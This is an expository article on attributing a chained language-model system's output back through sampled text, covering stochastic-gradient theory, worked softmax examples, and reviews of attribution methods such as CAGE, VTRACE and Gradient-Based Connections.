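# Attribution Across Sampled Tokens Between Chained Language-Model Calls

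## What happens to the gradient when one call's sampled text becomes another call's input?

A language model is a program that reads a text and computes how probable each possible next small piece of text is. Many systems run such models in chains, where one run, or *call*, writes a text that a second call reads as part of its input. The first call may draft a plan for the second to carry out, or summarise a document for the second to judge. In larger chains, such as those in *NeuroMAS* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), whole layers of calls pass messages forward, and every call reads the original question together with the messages from the previous layer.

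Attribution means assigning a number to part of a computation, such as an input word or an internal component, to measure its influence on a chosen output. Within a single call, a common tool for this is the gradient, which standard software computes automatically. When the output belongs to the second call and the part of interest is in the first, the gradient cannot be computed this way, because the first call's text is produced by choosing among separate words, and that choice is not differentiable.

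### From the first call's logits to the second call's input

Language models handle text as *tokens*: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token the model stores an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that stands for the token in all later arithmetic. The model's layers turn the embeddings of the input into further lists of numbers, called hidden states, and the last hidden state into one number for every item in the vocabulary. These last numbers are the *logits*. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a function called *softmax* turns the logits z into probabilities:

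p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit does not change them. In the *sampling step*, the system then chooses one token, either at random according to these probabilities or by taking the most probable one (*greedy* choice). To write a longer text, the model appends the chosen token to its input and repeats the process.

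A chain small enough to compute by hand shows all the difficulties. Call A sends a single token, *yes*, *no* or *maybe*, for which its logits are about 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are 7, 2 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Call B reads the token, and its output receives a *final score*: 0.9 after *yes*, 0.1 after *no* and 0.5 after *maybe*. The score might be, for instance, the probability that B computes for the word "approve". The *expected score*, the average over everything A could have sent, is

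F = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.70

although no single run ever produces a score of 0.70.

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps within one call as a sequence: hidden state, logits, sampled token, embedding of that token, next hidden state. When call A's output becomes call B's input, the system usually converts A's tokens into ordinary text, places the text in a prompt for B, and splits the prompt into tokens again. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a system for training models inside such software, points out that the token boundaries may move even though the characters stay the same, so the tokens B reads may not match the tokens A sampled one for one. This hardly matters for a one-word message such as *no*, but for a paragraph, an attribution to "the fifth token" must specify whether it means the fifth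 token A sampled or the fifth token of the message as B reads it.

### Where the derivative fails

A derivative is the rate at which an output changes as one of the numbers it depends on changes, and a *gradient* is the list of such derivatives. The chain rule builds the derivative of a long computation by multiplying the derivatives of its steps. There are four steps from A's logits to B's score: logits to probabilities, probabilities to token, token to embedding, and embedding to score. The first step has a derivative because softmax is smooth, and the last has one if the score is a smooth function of B's internal numbers. The middle two have none because tokens are discrete, with no intermediate values between tokens such as *yes* and *no*.

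Under greedy choice, the score is a single function of A's logits, but its derivative is zero everywhere except at a tie, where it is undefined. Suppose A sends *yes* and the score is 0.9. As the logit for *no* rises from 0.69, the score stays at 0.9 until the logit passes 1.95, then drops to 0.1. A gradient method would therefore wrongly assign A's logits no influence on B.

When the token is sampled at random, the score of a single run is a function of the logits only once the randomness is specified, since the same logits can otherwise yield three different scores. A common way to specify it is to draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, then choose *yes* if u is below 0.7, *no* if it is between 0.7 and 0.9, and *maybe* if it is above 0.9. With u held fixed, one can ask what a small change in the logits would have done to that run.

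A small change in a logit almost always leaves the sampled text unchanged. If the logit for *yes* rises by 0.1, the boundaries move from 0.7 and 0.9 to about 0.7206 and 0.9069. A run with u = 0.75 still sends *no*. The outcome changes only if u falls between the old and new positions of a boundary. At the first boundary, this happens in about 2.1% of runs, where *no* becomes *yes* and the score rises by 0.8. At the second, it happens in about 0.7% of runs, where *maybe* becomes *no* and the score falls by 0.4. Averaged over all runs, the change is 0.0206 × 0.8 − 0.0069 × 0.4, or about 0.0137, all of which comes from the fewer than 3% of runs where the text changes.

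The basic difficulty with discrete random programs, according to *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer and colleagues, 2022), is that as the change in the input shrinks, the jumps in the output stay the same size and only become rarer. The paper's simplest example is a coin that gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average outcome is p, so its derivative with respect to p is 1. But for a fixed random number, the derivative of the outcome is zero with probability one, so averaging the derivatives from single runs gives 0, however many runs are used. Moving a derivative inside an average is valid only under certain conditions, which the jump in the outcome violates.

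Rerunning the chain with slightly different logits and fresh random numbers gives an estimate that is correct on average but too noisy to be of much use. In the example, the difference between two independent runs, divided by the nudge of 0.1, has a standard deviation of about 4.5, while the value being estimated is about 0.14. Arya and colleagues note that the variance grows with the inverse square of the nudge, so a smaller nudge makes the estimate noisier.

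It may seem odd that gradients work at all inside a single call, given that every call samples dozens or thousands of tokens in succession. Asadulaev and colleagues give the reason. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw directly on the hidden states of earlier positions, and this route is differentiable from end to end. The software holds the sampled tokens fixed and differentiates along the attention route. What it misses is the route through the tokens themselves, that is, the fact that different hidden states would have led to different words. An older recurrent network fed by its own samples, they argue, has no such second route, and there the sampling step blocks everything. Two separate calls that exchange only text are in the same position as that recurrent network: B has no access to A's hidden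 states. (This last step is an inference from their argument; they analyse single models.)

### Two questions about influence

The broken derivative leaves two different questions one might want to answer. The first is what influenced *this* run, in which A sent *no* and B's score was 0.1. Which words in A's input made *no* more probable, and how much of B's low score came from reading it? The message is already known, so the answer concerns one sequence of events. The second is how the *expected* score would change if something inside A changed. That answer depends on the whole distribution of messages, including the many that A did not send in this run.

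The second question has a clear mathematical answer because the expected score is a smooth function of the logits, even though the score of a single run is not. The first question is harder to answer because what this run would have done under slightly different logits depends on the convention for mapping u to tokens. If the order along the interval were *yes*, *maybe*, *no*, the same nudge of 0.1 would turn some *maybe* runs into *yes* and some *no* runs into *maybe*. The average change would still be 0.0137, but it would come from different runs.

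The answers can also differ greatly in size. Suppose A gives *yes* a probability of 0.98 and each of the other two tokens 0.01, and *yes* is sampled. Replacing it with *no* would cut the score from 0.9 to 0.1, so the content of the message strongly affects B. But the derivative of the expected score with respect to the logit for *no* is only about −0.008, because a small increase in that logit leaves *no* almost as improbable as before. Asadulaev and colleagues prove a bound consistent with this small derivative. The contribution missing from the ordinary gradient is at most a constant times the square root of H / log|V|, where H is the entropy of the choice (a measure of its uncertainty, zero when one token is certain) and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. They take this as reassurance that the ordinary gradient loses little when the model is confident. That may be true for training, but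 the bound is less reassuring for attribution, because the derivative at the sampling step can be small even when everything downstream depends on the message.

### The stochastic computation graph

The standard formalism for the expected score comes from *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015), which represents a computation as an acyclic graph with three types of node. Input nodes hold the values we differentiate with respect to. Deterministic nodes compute a fixed function of the nodes that feed into them, and stochastic nodes draw a random value from a distribution that those nodes determine. Some deterministic nodes are costs, and the aim is to find the gradient of their expected sum. In the example, the only cost is the final score, and the mathematics is the same whether we want that score to be high or low.

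An input *influences* a later node if any path connects them. It *deterministically influences* the node if at least one of those paths has no stochastic node between them. A's logits influence B's score only through the sampled token, so they do not influence it deterministically. Schulman and colleagues describe a path that passes through a stochastic node as "blocked".

Their main theorem states that the gradient of the expected cost is the expected value of the sum of two terms. The first term has a contribution from every stochastic node that the input reaches deterministically. Each contribution is the gradient of the log-probability of the value sampled at that node, multiplied by the sum of the costs downstream of it. The second term is the sum of the ordinary derivatives of every cost that the input reaches by a deterministic path. For A's logits, the second term is zero, so the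 whole gradient comes from the first.

In real chains the second term often returns. If A and B both receive the user's question, as the calls in *NeuroMAS* do, then the question affects B's score along two paths, one through A's message and one directly. The theorem adds the two contributions. An ordinary gradient computed inside B contains only the direct one, with no indication that the other is missing. If B also samples its answer, the answer becomes another stochastic node, and B's log-probabilities enter the first term alongside A's. Lu and colleagues use this structure. The probability of a complete run is the product of the probabilities of its texts, each given what its call had read, and they don't differentiate through the content of any message.

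The theorem requires only that the token's probability be differentiable with respect to A's logits, but the score can depend on the token in any way. Attribution into A is therefore possible even if B is a model behind a commercial API that exposes no internal values and the score comes from running B's code against a set of tests.

### The exact gradient in the example

With three possible messages there is no need to estimate anything. The derivative of a softmax probability p_i with respect to logit z_k is p_i × (1 − p_k) if i and k are the same token, and −p_i × p_k if they differ. Putting this into F = Σ_i p_i f_i, where f_i is the final score after token i, gives

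∂F/∂z_k = p_k f_k − p_k Σ_i p_i f_i = p_k × (f_k − F)

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derive the same expression for any softmax choice among actions with fixed rewards. For the three tokens it yields:

- *yes*: 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.70) = 0.14
- *no*: 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.70) = −0.12
- *maybe*: 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.70) = −0.02

A nudge of 0.1 to the logit for *yes* should thus raise the expected score by about 0.014. Counting the runs that changed gave 0.0137, which differs slightly because the nudge is not infinitesimal. The three values add up to zero because raising all the logits together changes nothing.

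*Maybe* has a negative value, even though its score of 0.5 is well above the lowest, because raising its logit takes probability from the other two tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. Most of it comes from *yes*, so the average score falls. The value is also scaled by p_k, so a message that A almost never sends gets a value near zero even if it would be disastrous for B.

The gradient continues from the logits into A by the ordinary chain rule. If a component inside A raises the logit for *yes* by 1 and the logit for *no* by 0.5 per unit of activity, the derivative of B's expected score with respect to that activity is 1 × 0.14 + 0.5 × (−0.12) = 0.08. This derivative attributes B's expected score to the inside of A, and it describes the system that actually runs, with real tokens and no approximation.

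### Sampling settings belong in the formula

That last claim holds only if the probabilities in the formula are the ones the system samples from. Most deployed systems adjust them first. A *sampling temperature* T divides every logit by T before the softmax, so values below 1 favour the most likely tokens. *Truncation* discards improbable tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) describes the common rules: top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities together reach p, min-p keeps every token with at least a given fraction of the top token's probability, and ε-sampling keeps every token above a fixed probability threshold.

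With a temperature the gradient becomes p_k × (f_k − F) / T, where p and F both refer to the adjusted distribution. Under truncation the original formula applies to the tokens that survive, and the others get zero. The same three logits then give different answers:

| Setting | Probabilities (*yes*, *no*, *maybe*) | Expected score | Gradient (*yes*, *no*, *maybe*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14, −0.12, −0.02 |
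| Temperature 0.5, no truncation | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.12, −0.11, −0.01 |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 0.78, 0.22, 0 | 0.72 | 0.14, −0.14, 0 |

Truncation also brings back part of the original problem, because the expected score is no longer smooth everywhere. With k = 2, the derivative with respect to the logit of *maybe* is zero until that logit overtakes the logit of *no*. At that point *maybe* replaces *no* as one of the two tokens that can be sampled, and the expected score jumps from 0.72 to 0.81.

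Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning meet the same problem, because they sample texts with one program and recompute the probabilities with another. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) specifies that the recorded probabilities include every sampling adjustment and the rescaling. *Stale but Stable* (2026) notes that under top-p, discarded tokens have zero probability in the sampling program but still have some in the training program. It describes one remedy, which is to set the discarded logits to minus infinity in the training program too. Its own experiments use the simpler method of turning truncation off. That method doesn't suit someone explaining a chain already in use, because turning truncation off would change the chain they want to explain.

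### Why enumeration stops at short messages

The exact gradient requires a score for every message A could send. If the message is one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, that means running B 100,000 times, which takes a lot of compute but is possible. A message of 20 tokens, about a sentence, has 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible versions.

The formula also holds for longer messages. For a choice made partway through, f_k becomes the expected final score if token k comes next, F becomes the expected score just before the choice, and the result is multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. Mei and colleagues prove a general result of this form for sequences of choices. But each expected score is an average over every way the message could continue, so the formula still requires a sum over possible continuations.

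Even after truncation, a 100-token message has about 10^30 possible versions if just two tokens survive at each step. Li and colleagues observe that post-trained models are often so confident that only a few tokens survive at each step, which shrinks the tree of possible texts. Their algorithm searches this tree without repeating a branch, always taking the most probable unexplored branch next. They acknowledge that visiting the whole tree can remain infeasible, but a partial search still bounds the expected score. If final scores lie between 0 and 1 and the visited texts carry 60% of the probability, the unvisited texts leave the expected score uncertain by up to 0.4, which is larger than every effect in the example above.

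For messages of realistic length, the exact gradient is well defined but infeasible to compute. One can estimate it from a modest number of sampled texts with the score-function estimator, or replace the sampling step with a differentiable surrogate such as the straight-through estimator or Gumbel-softmax.

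## What can be learned by attributing each call separately and joining the results through the text?

The most common way to explain a chain leaves out the sampling step. It records the text that call A sent, holds that text fixed, and explains the two calls separately. The explanation of A shows why the words of the message were probable, and the explanation of B shows how the final score responded to them. Both explanations can use ordinary gradients, and the message connects them.

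If A read the input X and wrote the tokens y_1 to y_n, the log-probability of the whole message is a sum over its tokens:

log p(y_1 … y_n | X) = Σ_i log p(y_i | X, y_1 … y_{i−1})

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) explain the probability of a recorded text, counting a piece of the input as influential if removing it would make that text much less probable. One application, "thought attribution", resembles a chain because it attributes a model's final answer to sentences of the reasoning that the same model wrote beforehand. Measuring the effect of each removal directly would require rerunning the model once for every missing piece. A gradient avoids these reruns by approximating the effect from the slope at the original input, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn to predict it from the model's attention weights.

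### The choice of target

An attribution always explains some number, its *target*, and for a token that A has written there are four common choices:

- the token's logit, z_k
- its log-probability, z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j)
- the difference between its logit and that of some other token, z_k − z_c
- the whole distribution, meaning how far all the probabilities move together

These can give quite different answers. Take call A from before, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for *yes*, *no* and *maybe*, and the run in which it sent *no*. Suppose A was reading an expense claim in which three words affect its logits. For each unit of a word's strength, *request* raises all three logits by 2. *Unsigned* lowers the logit for *yes* by 1 and raises the one for *no* by 1. *Unclear* raises the logit for *no* by 0.5 and the one for *maybe* by 3.

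The derivative of a token's log-probability is the change in its own logit minus the probability-weighted average change over all tokens. For *unsigned* that gives 1 − (0.7 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = 1.5. For the whole distribution, a natural measure is the variance of the three changes under the same probabilities. After a small nudge of size ε, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are, is about ½ε² times this variance.

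| Target | *request* | *unsigned* | *unclear* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of *no* | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Log-probability of *no* | 0 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Logit of *no* minus logit of *yes* | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Logit of *no* minus logit of *maybe* | 0 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Whole distribution (variance) | 0 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

If the target is the logit of *no*, the most influential word is *request*, even though it raises all three logits equally and so has no effect on what A writes. If the target is the log-probability, the most influential word is *unsigned*, and if it is the whole distribution, the word is *unclear*. The sign of the attribution to *unclear* also depends on the contrast, since the word favours *no* over *yes* but strongly favours *maybe* over *no*. All of these figures are correct, so a heatmap of "the words that caused the message" is hard to interpret without knowing which row it comes from.

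### Three targets for the same prediction

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, put several targets into one formula. Let y be the model's last hidden state and x_t the embedding of the input token at position t. The Jacobian J_t is the table of derivatives of every number in y with respect to every number in x_t. For a chosen direction v in the space of hidden states, the influence of the token is

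Influence_t = ‖vᵀ J_t‖

To a first approximation, this is the furthest that y can move along v when x_t changes by a small fixed amount. A single backward pass computes it for all input tokens, and the choice of v determines the target.

*Semantic Scope* uses the weights that turn y into the logit of one chosen token, so its target is that logit. *Fisher Scope* uses the direction in which a small movement of y changes the whole distribution most. This is the leading eigenvector of Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where W turns hidden states into logits and p is the list of probabilities. The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ also produces the variances in the example, but Fisher Scope keeps only the most sensitive direction. *Temperature Scope* uses the direction of y itself. A longer y scales up all the logits and sharpens the distribution, so the target is the model's confidence.

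Liu and colleagues apply all three to one sequence of numbers from the Lorenz system, a chaotic model from atmospheric science, which LLaMA-3.2 had to continue. Its prediction was a bell-shaped distribution over about 20 numbers, including the true value, 84. With 84 as its target, Semantic Scope highlighted the inputs that raised the logit of 84, without measuring support for nearby numbers. Fisher Scope gave little weight to the early part of the sequence. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that it measures effects on the entire vocabulary, most of which isn't numbers. Temperature Scope highlighted earlier stretches that resembled the most recent values. They prefer the Temperature Scope map for forecasting, but this is a judgement about which target suits the task, because there is no independent record of which inputs the model used.

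A quantitative test also covered six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 passages each from LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a story passage, and IWSLT2017, a German-to-English translation dataset. The test replaces the 5, 10 and 20% of input tokens that a method rates most influential with zeros and measures the change in the log-probability of the correct next token, so a more negative score is better. For Qwen2.5 3B on LAMBADA, random removal scored −0.29, the simple product of gradient and input −1.39, Semantic Scope −1.34, Fisher Scope −1.41 and Temperature Scope −1.55.

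Somewhat surprisingly, the two methods with no access to the correct token beat the one that targets it. Liu and colleagues conclude that influence on the whole distribution is a better guide to what matters than influence on one logit. But the margins don't support much of a general ranking. On LLaMA-3.2 3B and LAMBADA, the three Scopes score between −1.16 and −1.17. On Gemma-3 4B and translation, Temperature Scope scores −0.99, behind every other gradient method they tried. The test does establish that all of them find words that matter within a call far better than chance.

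All three influences are also lengths, so they have no sign. In one example, "deceive" had more influence than any other word on the logit of "truthful", but a reader can't tell from the score alone whether it raised or lowered that logit.

### The wrong token against the right one

Under greedy choice, the sign of the difference between two tokens' logits determines which of the two the model would choose over the other. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, use this difference as the attribution target to study why models fail on four standard benchmarks. For each failure, they look for the first wrong token and a better alternative, then explain the gap between the two logits with *layer-wise relevance propagation*. This method distributes the gap backwards through the layers to the input, using a fixed rule for each type of component. Positive relevance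 means that an input word supported the wrong token, and negative relevance means that it supported the better one.

Most of the difficulty is in finding the pair of tokens. Four language models propose the first token where the answer goes wrong, and human annotators check the cases where at least two agree. The alternative must be a high-ranking token that leads to a correct answer when it replaces the wrong one. The wrong token's logit must also be more than 1 above the alternative's, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable.

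| Benchmark | What it tests | Failures | Share with a clean pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

That is about 196 of 926 failures, or 21%. The condition that the replacement must repair the outcome is the right one for the handoff between two calls, because it connects the token to the result. The procedure found no such token in the other 79% of failures. Some of those may have had one that the proposers missed or that fell below the threshold, so 21% is a lower bound. Still, the low figure is a reason not to assume that a bad result in call B was caused by one bad word in A's message.

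In the cases with a clean pair, the results are useful but uneven. One user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, wrote a comma where " and" would have worked. The word "commas" in the instruction received no relevance against the comma in this model, though it counted clearly against it in the larger Qwen3-4B. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, a heatmap over the input was enough to show a pattern of this kind in most cases. On MATH, a substantial fraction of failures stayed unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced relevance through the layers. In one of the MATH failures, the model had written "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" and continued with 0 when the correct next digit was 1. Relevance scores for the input words can't show how the model calculated the power.

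"Explained" here means that a reader who already knew the right answer could see a plausible pattern. Two of the authors checked this independently. Masking tests give some firmer support, since masking an average of about two top-ranked input tokens was enough to turn the model away from the wrong token.

### From the answer back to the prompt

Each of these attributions stops at the input of the call that wrote the token. B's input is A's message, so an attribution of B's answer reaches the words of that message but not A's prompt. Tracing the answer back to A's prompt requires composing two attributions, one from B's answer to the words of the message and one from those words to the prompt.

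Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, work out such a composition for one model's generation, where the answer depends on reasoning that the model itself wrote earlier. Their method, CAGE, has four steps:

1. For every generated token, apply any within-call attribution method to all earlier tokens, both prompt and generated, and store the scores as one row of a table T.
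2. Replace negative scores with zero and divide each row by its sum, so that A_ij = max(T_ij, 0) / Σ_j max(T_ij, 0).
3. Multiply the shares along every path through the graph and add up all the paths: A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Every link runs forward in time, so no path is longer than the text and the sum is finite.
4. Take the row for the answer and keep the columns for the prompt. If the answer has several tokens, add their rows.

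One can picture the result as a random walk that starts at an answer token and keeps stepping back to an earlier token, with probabilities equal to the shares, until it reaches the prompt. A prompt token's attribution is the probability that the walk ends there, so the attributions for one answer token always sum to 1.

The same arithmetic applies to a chain. Suppose call A reads two sentences, P and Q, and writes a message of two tokens, m₁ and m₂. Call B reads the message and its own instruction R, and writes one token.

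| Token being explained | Raw scores | Shares after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | P 1.8, Q 0.2 | P 0.9, Q 0.1 |
| m₂ | P 0.2, Q 0.6, m₁ 1.2 | P 0.1, Q 0.3, m₁ 0.6 |
| B's answer | m₁ 1.0, m₂ 0.6, R 0.4 | m₁ 0.5, m₂ 0.3, R 0.2 |

Three paths lead from P to the answer. The path through m₁ alone contributes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, the path through m₂ alone contributes 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and the path through m₁ and then m₂ contributes 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.162. P therefore receives about 0.64. Q receives about 0.16 by the same method, and R receives 0.2. An attribution that counted only direct links would give P and Q nothing, because neither was in B's input.

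Multiplying the two halves of a path is a convention for passing credit along. It resembles the chain rule, but the chain rule would need the missing derivative at the sampling step. B's half measures an effect on B's output, while A's half measures an effect on the probability of a word. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence and say that it is not a direct reading of the model's internal computation.

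Normalisation discards information too. Suppose Q's raw score for m₁ were −1.6, meaning that Q counted strongly against the word A wrote. Clipping sets this score to zero, and Q ends up with a small positive share of 0.09 in B's answer, which doesn't show that Q counted against m₁. Dividing by the row sum also removes scale. Raw scores of 0.02 and 0.01 produce the same shares as scores of 2 and 1, so even if A would have written a word after almost any input, normalisation still assigns all of that word's credit to the actual input.

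Walker and Ewetz use both steps because values can otherwise grow explosively or switch sign from link to link as the sum proceeds. Their ablation only partly supports this choice. With Qwen 3 8B and attributions computed by removing sentences, dropping the division by row sums raised the deletion score, where lower is better, from 0.186 to 0.212. With attributions that combine attention and integrated gradients (gradients averaged along a path from a neutral input), the same change lowered the score slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346, although they write that relaxing either constraint consistently makes results worse.

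The main evidence for composition comes from tests that delete prompt sentences in order of their attribution and track how fast the probability of the original output falls. Across four models, three datasets, five base methods and two versions of the score, CAGE beat direct-only attribution in all 120 comparisons, with average improvements of 11 to 16%. A separate test, on arithmetic questions padded with irrelevant sentences, measured the proportion of relevant sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. With Qwen 3 4B and sentence removal, it raised the proportion from 0.19 to 0.44. The highest proportion in any setting was 0.635, which left more than a third of the relevant sentences outside that range.

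Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, apply the same idea to models that read images as well as text, again within a single generated response. Their method, VTRACE, takes its direct links from the attention mechanism. A link is strong if what the earlier token contributed points in the same direction as the total update at the later token. They also drop negative values, but they divide the whole matrix W by its single largest entry, giving Ŵ, and weight paths by their length:

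R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

Dividing by the largest entry keeps the differences in strength between rows, which CAGE removes, but the totals no longer add up to 1. The weight γ matters a good deal for chains. Applying this formula to the example's raw scores gives Q and R similar values of 0.20 and 0.22 with γ = 1, but 0.05 and 0.11 with γ = 0.5. The calls are the same in both cases, but everything in A's prompt is at least two links away from B's answer, and a γ below 1 discounts it for that distance alone.

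An example from Yuan and colleagues shows why adding up all the paths can matter. The evidence for an answer was an officer's cap in the picture. The cap ranked 164th among 176 image patches by direct links, 51st by its single strongest path, and second when all the paths were added together. In average scores for Qwen3-VL-8B over six benchmarks, removing the indirect paths from VTRACE cut the insertion score for images and text together from 0.610 to 0.470 (higher is better) and raised the deletion score from 0.187 to 0.273 (lower is better). No other part of the method made nearly as much difference. Compared with the best of seven earlier methods, the full version improved insertion by 7.1% and deletion by 18.0%.

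These high scores show how well the attribution predicts the probability of the recorded response when the input is damaged, but not what the model would have written instead. At each step of the test, Yuan and colleagues compute the probability of every word of the recorded response given the damaged input *and the recorded words before it*, so the intermediate reasoning stays in place even when the evidence that led to it is gone.

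### Gradient-Based Connections

*GBC* (Gradient-Based Connections; Yang, Alrabah and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct use of this approach between separate agents, each with its own prompt. The agents form a graph without loops, in which each agent reads its predecessors' outputs and writes its own text. The aim is to find which agent was responsible for a bad result and improve its prompt.

For each agent v and each predecessor u, the method computes how sensitive the probability of v's recorded output is to the embeddings of u's text. Write P_v for the product of the probabilities of all the tokens v wrote, e_t for the embedding of the t-th token of u's text, and g_t for the gradient of P_v with respect to e_t. Yang and colleagues compare four ways to turn these gradients into one weight for the connection:

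- the mean over tokens of ‖g_t‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in g_t
- the maximum over tokens of ‖g_t‖₁
- the mean over tokens of the product g_t · e_t
- the maximum over tokens of the same product

The target is a probability, but using the log-probability would lead to the same choice of predecessor, because the two gradients differ only by the factor P_v, which is the same for all of v's predecessors.

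By default, the method then keeps only the strongest predecessor of each output, and which one is strongest can depend on the formula. Suppose one predecessor wrote ten tokens, a decisive one with a gradient norm of 5 and nine with norms of 0.1, while another wrote three tokens with norms of 1. The means are 0.59 and 1, so the mean rule keeps the second text. The maxima are 5 and 1, so the maximum rule keeps the first. In each case, the explanation omits the other text. The product rules give signed scores, so they can drop a predecessor whose text made v's output much less probable.

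The software sends a text, which Yang and colleagues call a verbal loss, back along the remaining connections. It lists what the system produced beside what it should have produced, including the items it missed or invented. The software attaches this text, unchanged, to the sequence of agent outputs that led to it. GPT-4 then reads the sequences and rewrites the agents' prompts, typically by adding warnings with examples of past failures. The gradient weights only determine which outputs appear in the sequences GPT-4 reads, and never multiply the loss or each other.

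The gradient runs from v's output back to the embeddings of the words that u wrote and stops there. For the previous link, the software starts again from the probability of u's whole output. No derivative of the final result reaches a hidden state or a logit inside u, so the method's results about u concern the words u sent.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on two benchmarks, MultiWOZ and τ-bench. They used 100 conversations from MultiWOZ, which covers topics such as hotels, trains and restaurants. *Joint goal accuracy* is the share of turns at which the system has correctly recorded everything the user wants, and *Success* is the share of conversations in which it supplies the information the user asked for. In τ-bench, agents act for a shop's customers by calling software tools. An agent earns the overall reward only if it takes the right actions and gives a complete reply. All figures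 are percentages.

| System | MultiWOZ accuracy, Qwen / Llama | MultiWOZ Success, Qwen / Llama | τ-bench reward, Qwen / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 44.4 / 40.3 | 40 / 71 | 22.6 / 7.0 |
| Several agents, original prompts | 28.9 / 24.3 | 80 / 57 | 13.0 / 6.1 |
| Optimised, mean norm | 54.4 / 28.6 | 94 / 7 | 13.9 / 8.7 |
| Optimised, maximum norm | 53.0 / 36.7 | 95 / 54 | 24.3 / 9.6 |
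| Optimised, mean product | 51.9 / 39.0 | 83 / 59 | 24.3 / 8.7 |
| Optimised, maximum product | 51.0 / 38.9 | 86 / 62 | 17.4 / 9.6 |

For Qwen-3-32B, joint goal accuracy on MultiWOZ rises from 28.9 to 54.4, ten points above the single agent. On τ-bench, the best variants raise the score from 13.0 to 24.3, slightly above the single agent's 22.6. The reported percentages are all consistent with a test set of 115 tasks, in which case that lead would be two tasks.

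For Llama-3.3-70B, however, Success on MultiWOZ fell from 57 to 7 with the mean-norm weights. None of the four variants matched the single Llama agent on either accuracy or Success.

Yang and colleagues' results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the gradients. They report no control with random weights, in which the software would pick a predecessor by chance and leave everything else unchanged, and none in which GPT-4 sees the outputs of all the agents. These controls matter because GPT-4 also receives the correct answers and a list of the errors, which could improve the prompts under almost any selection of outputs. For Qwen on MultiWOZ, all four formulas raise accuracy by 22 to 26 points and differ from one another by less than 4. We would expect this if most of the gain came from what the formulas have in common, although four good selection rules would also produce similar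 gains. On τ-bench the formulas differ more, from 13.9 to 24.3, but the mean norm, which gives the best accuracy on MultiWOZ, is the worst there.

Yang and colleagues check attribution more directly. They count an attribution as accurate if the sequence of outputs contains the agents responsible for the subject of the conversation, such as the hotel agent for a conversation about hotels. By this measure the two norm formulas are the most accurate for both models, and the paper concludes that better attribution goes with better optimisation. This holds for Qwen on MultiWOZ, but the order is reversed for Llama, where the two norm formulas give the lowest accuracy and the lowest Success of the four. The measure is also loose, since an agent can be the right one for the subject without having caused the error.

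### What the joint leaves out

With the text held fixed, these methods give a reasonable answer to part of the first of the two questions about influence: which inputs made the recorded message probable, and which of its words B's output was sensitive to. Joining the two attributions assumes that A could have affected B only through the recorded words, which was true in this run. But A's effect on B's score also depends on the words A could have sent instead, which neither attribution includes.

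In the expense claim example, joining the separate attributions gives a very different ratio between two words than the exact gradient of the expected score does. With the log-probability of *no* as the target, *unsigned* scores 1.5 and *unclear* 0.1. Joining these to B multiplies both by the weight that B gives to the word *no*, so the ratio stays at 15 to 1. The exact gradient's values for the three logits were 0.14, −0.12 and −0.02. Multiplying these by the words' effects on the logits gives −0.26 for *unsigned* and −0.12 for *unclear*, a ratio of about 2 to 1. *Unclear* acts mostly through *maybe*, a message that A didn't send in this run but sends in one run out of ten.

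In an extreme case, the joined attribution can show an influence that doesn't exist. Suppose B's score is 0.1 whatever A sends. Then f_k equals F for every token, so the exact gradient p_k × (f_k − F) is zero and A's input has no effect on the score. B's gradient with respect to the embedding of *no* may still be well above zero, because it measures how the score would change if the embedding moved slightly towards a point that belongs to no token. A method that normalises its scores would then divide that credit among the words of the claim.

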